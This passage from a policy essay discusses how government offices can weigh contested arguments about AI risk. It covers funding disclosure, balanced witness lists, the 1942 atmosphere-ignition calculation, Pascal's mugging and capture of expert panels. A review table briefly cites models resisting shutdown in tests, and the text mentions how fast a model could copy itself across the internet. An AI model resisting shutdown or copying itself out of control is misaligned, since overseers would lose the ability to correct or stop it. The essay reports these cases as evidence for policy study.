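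Disclosure can also make readers discount good work. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. When the summary named a drug company as the funder, doctors had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drug, even when the trial was rigorous.

An office should still ask who paid, because it can't look for slanted evidence without knowing which way the slant would go. But it should ask for the data and reasoning at the same time, so that staff can check them for slant instead of just trusting the speaker less. The US House of Representatives already makes outside witnesses disclose related funding from the federal government and foreign governments. It could add funding from companies and philanthropists, the main funders of the AI debate.

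Balanced witness lists have their own problems. In autumn 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed forums on AI with more than 150 guests. Guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji, who had audited Amazon's face analysis software. One later forum was about catastrophic risk. In May 2024 the senators published a plan in which they called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development and left committees to work out most rules on AI. A coalition of civil society groups complained in a rival report that the plan favoured industry.

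The guests had been a fair mixture, but a varied list does not guarantee that senators give each guest's argument the same weight. Committees might do better to choose witnesses for their expertise on each disputed premise than for the side they take. For a hearing on engineered viruses, that would mean inviting a virologist and someone who has tested chatbots, rather than a believer and a sceptic about AI risk who both study neural networks.

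### Whether a bomb could set fire to the sky

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few physicists in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them was Edward Teller, who dismissed Carl Sagan's warnings four decades later. Teller raised the possibility that the explosion's heat would fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. This would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

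Edward Teller's worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere sounded unserious, but the physicists did not dismiss it for that reason. Hans Bethe checked Teller's assumptions and soon concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, and the work continued. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

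They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast radiation would carry the heat away, both of which depend on temperature. If heating outpaced the losses at some temperature, a fire could spread. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. They also admitted that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, which made further work "highly desirable".

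Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that any such chance had remained. Whichever account is right, Compton was describing a decision threshold, and a few experts had done the analysis at very little cost compared with the bomb.

Extinction from AI is much harder to check. The physicists had equations for radiation and fair estimates for fusion, while nobody has an equation for what a superintelligent system would do. Even good physicists get such calculations wrong. The designers of the 1954 Bikini bomb underestimated its power because they overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. An office that wants to copy the physicists should ask for calculations on the parts of the AI argument that allow them, such as how fast a model could copy itself across the internet,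 and have a second team check the results.

### One review sheet for three claims

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 booklet for policymakers, suggests five questions for anyone proposing a policy. Who or what is the relevant actor? What is the evidence? What kind of risk is it? What evidence would change your mind? Do you expect that evidence before it is too late to act? The booklet is linked to a project with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the questions do not favour any side of the debate.

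The sheet below adapts them and adds the disputed premise and a step that current evidence would justify. It leaves out the speaker's name, which a reviewer can add later for any premise that must be taken on trust. The existential-risk claim is Yampolskiy's. Koçak and colleagues drew the industry claim from an interview with Altman. The AI ethics claim uses the British police tests of December 2025.

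| | Existential-risk camp | AI ethics camp | Industry camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI | Police should not use face recognition that wrongly matches Black and Asian people far more often | AI will create and improve jobs as well as destroy them, so the change is no cause for concern |
| Kind of risk | Loss of control | Unequal treatment by police | Lost income and rising inequality |
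| Premise in dispute | One failure would be unrecoverable | Officers' checks do not catch the false matches | New jobs will come soon enough, and the gains will spread |
| Evidence now | Reasoning from flaws in ordinary software; models resisting shutdown in tests | The government's own measurements | Earlier technologies created many new jobs |
| What would change minds | A control method that keeps working as models improve | Tests of the new software at the settings police use | Pay and re-employment of people who lose jobs to AI |
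| In time? | Perhaps not | Yes | Partly |
| Step justified now | Test for resistance to shutdown and report failures | Stop low-confidence searches until the tests are published | Track displaced workers and prepare support |

The police claim is the most ready for a decision because the evidence is direct and better evidence is easy to get. Yampolskiy's claim may well be true, but it isn't enough to justify a ban. Nobody can guarantee that a dam or an airliner will be safe forever, and people use both. An advocate would also have to show that failure is reasonably likely and would be irreversible.

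Altman's claim benefits most from the usual filter, since people seldom ridicule optimistic forecasts about jobs. Judged by the same questions as the other claims on the sheet, it looks less secure. The United Nations panel reports that more than 60 percent of jobs in 2018 had not existed in 1945, but stresses that the benefits of new technology also depended on investment in skills and institutions. "No cause for concern" also contains a value judgement. The investor Ray Dalio, whom Koçak and colleagues compared with Altman, agrees that automation brings benefits on average but considers the harm to the people left behind an emergency.

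### Flooding, tiny probabilities, false balance and capture

If an office promises to look again at rejected arguments, people will send it more, especially since language models make arguments easy to write. Suppose the office comes to receive 1,000 arguments a year, and still only 20 of them are sound. At the same error rates, staff would reject six sound arguments and 686 unsound ones, so a rejected argument would have a less than 1 percent chance of being sound. Recovering each sound argument would cost more than $45,000, which is still little to pay when the argument concerns a possible disaster, but too much for most subjects.

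An office can limit the damage by setting a fixed number of review hours, merging arguments that rest on the same premises, and asking people to fill in the sheet before they submit. Because filling in forms favours people with time and staff, the office should also keep a few hours for arguments picked at random, including badly written ones.

Anyone can also demand attention by describing a vast enough harm. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. Suppose a $1 million programme might save all 8 billion people. If the chance of success is one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $125 each. If the chance is one in a trillion, each life saved costs $125 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition, so policymakers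 should ignore such estimates unless a calculation or a record of similar events supports the probability.

The extinction argument does not depend on numbers that small. Even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12 percent is about one in 800. That figure is still a judgement, and CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests that it would be more honest to report a range. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides hidden, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. An official who receives both numbers can see how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, and whether it would be worth paying to look at the hidden sides.

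Giving rejected arguments a hearing could also make settled questions look open. Derek Koehler (2016) told people exactly how many economists on a panel took each side of various questions. Those who also read comments from one economist on each side were worse at telling strong agreement from weak. A committee that invites one witness for each view may therefore mislead its members, even if it also tells them how many experts hold each view. It can reduce the risk by calling opposing witnesses only on premises that experts really dispute, and by having a neutral expert describe what is settled before the witnesses speak.

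A panel that decides which arguments are sound gives everyone with an interest in the answer a reason to influence it. The United Nations (2026) describes its panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution because they serve in a personal capacity. But they still have employers and careers, and one of them, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. Excluding everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know how the most advanced systems work.

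Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the United Nations panel. He is highly qualified and has been open about his fears, but by Goldman's rule, two reports under the same chair are weaker evidence than two from largely independent groups. The panel could publish its members' interests and any written dissents, and rotate its chairs. Governments could also pay a separate group, including sceptics, to recheck a few of the panel's most important findings each year without seeing how the panel reached them.
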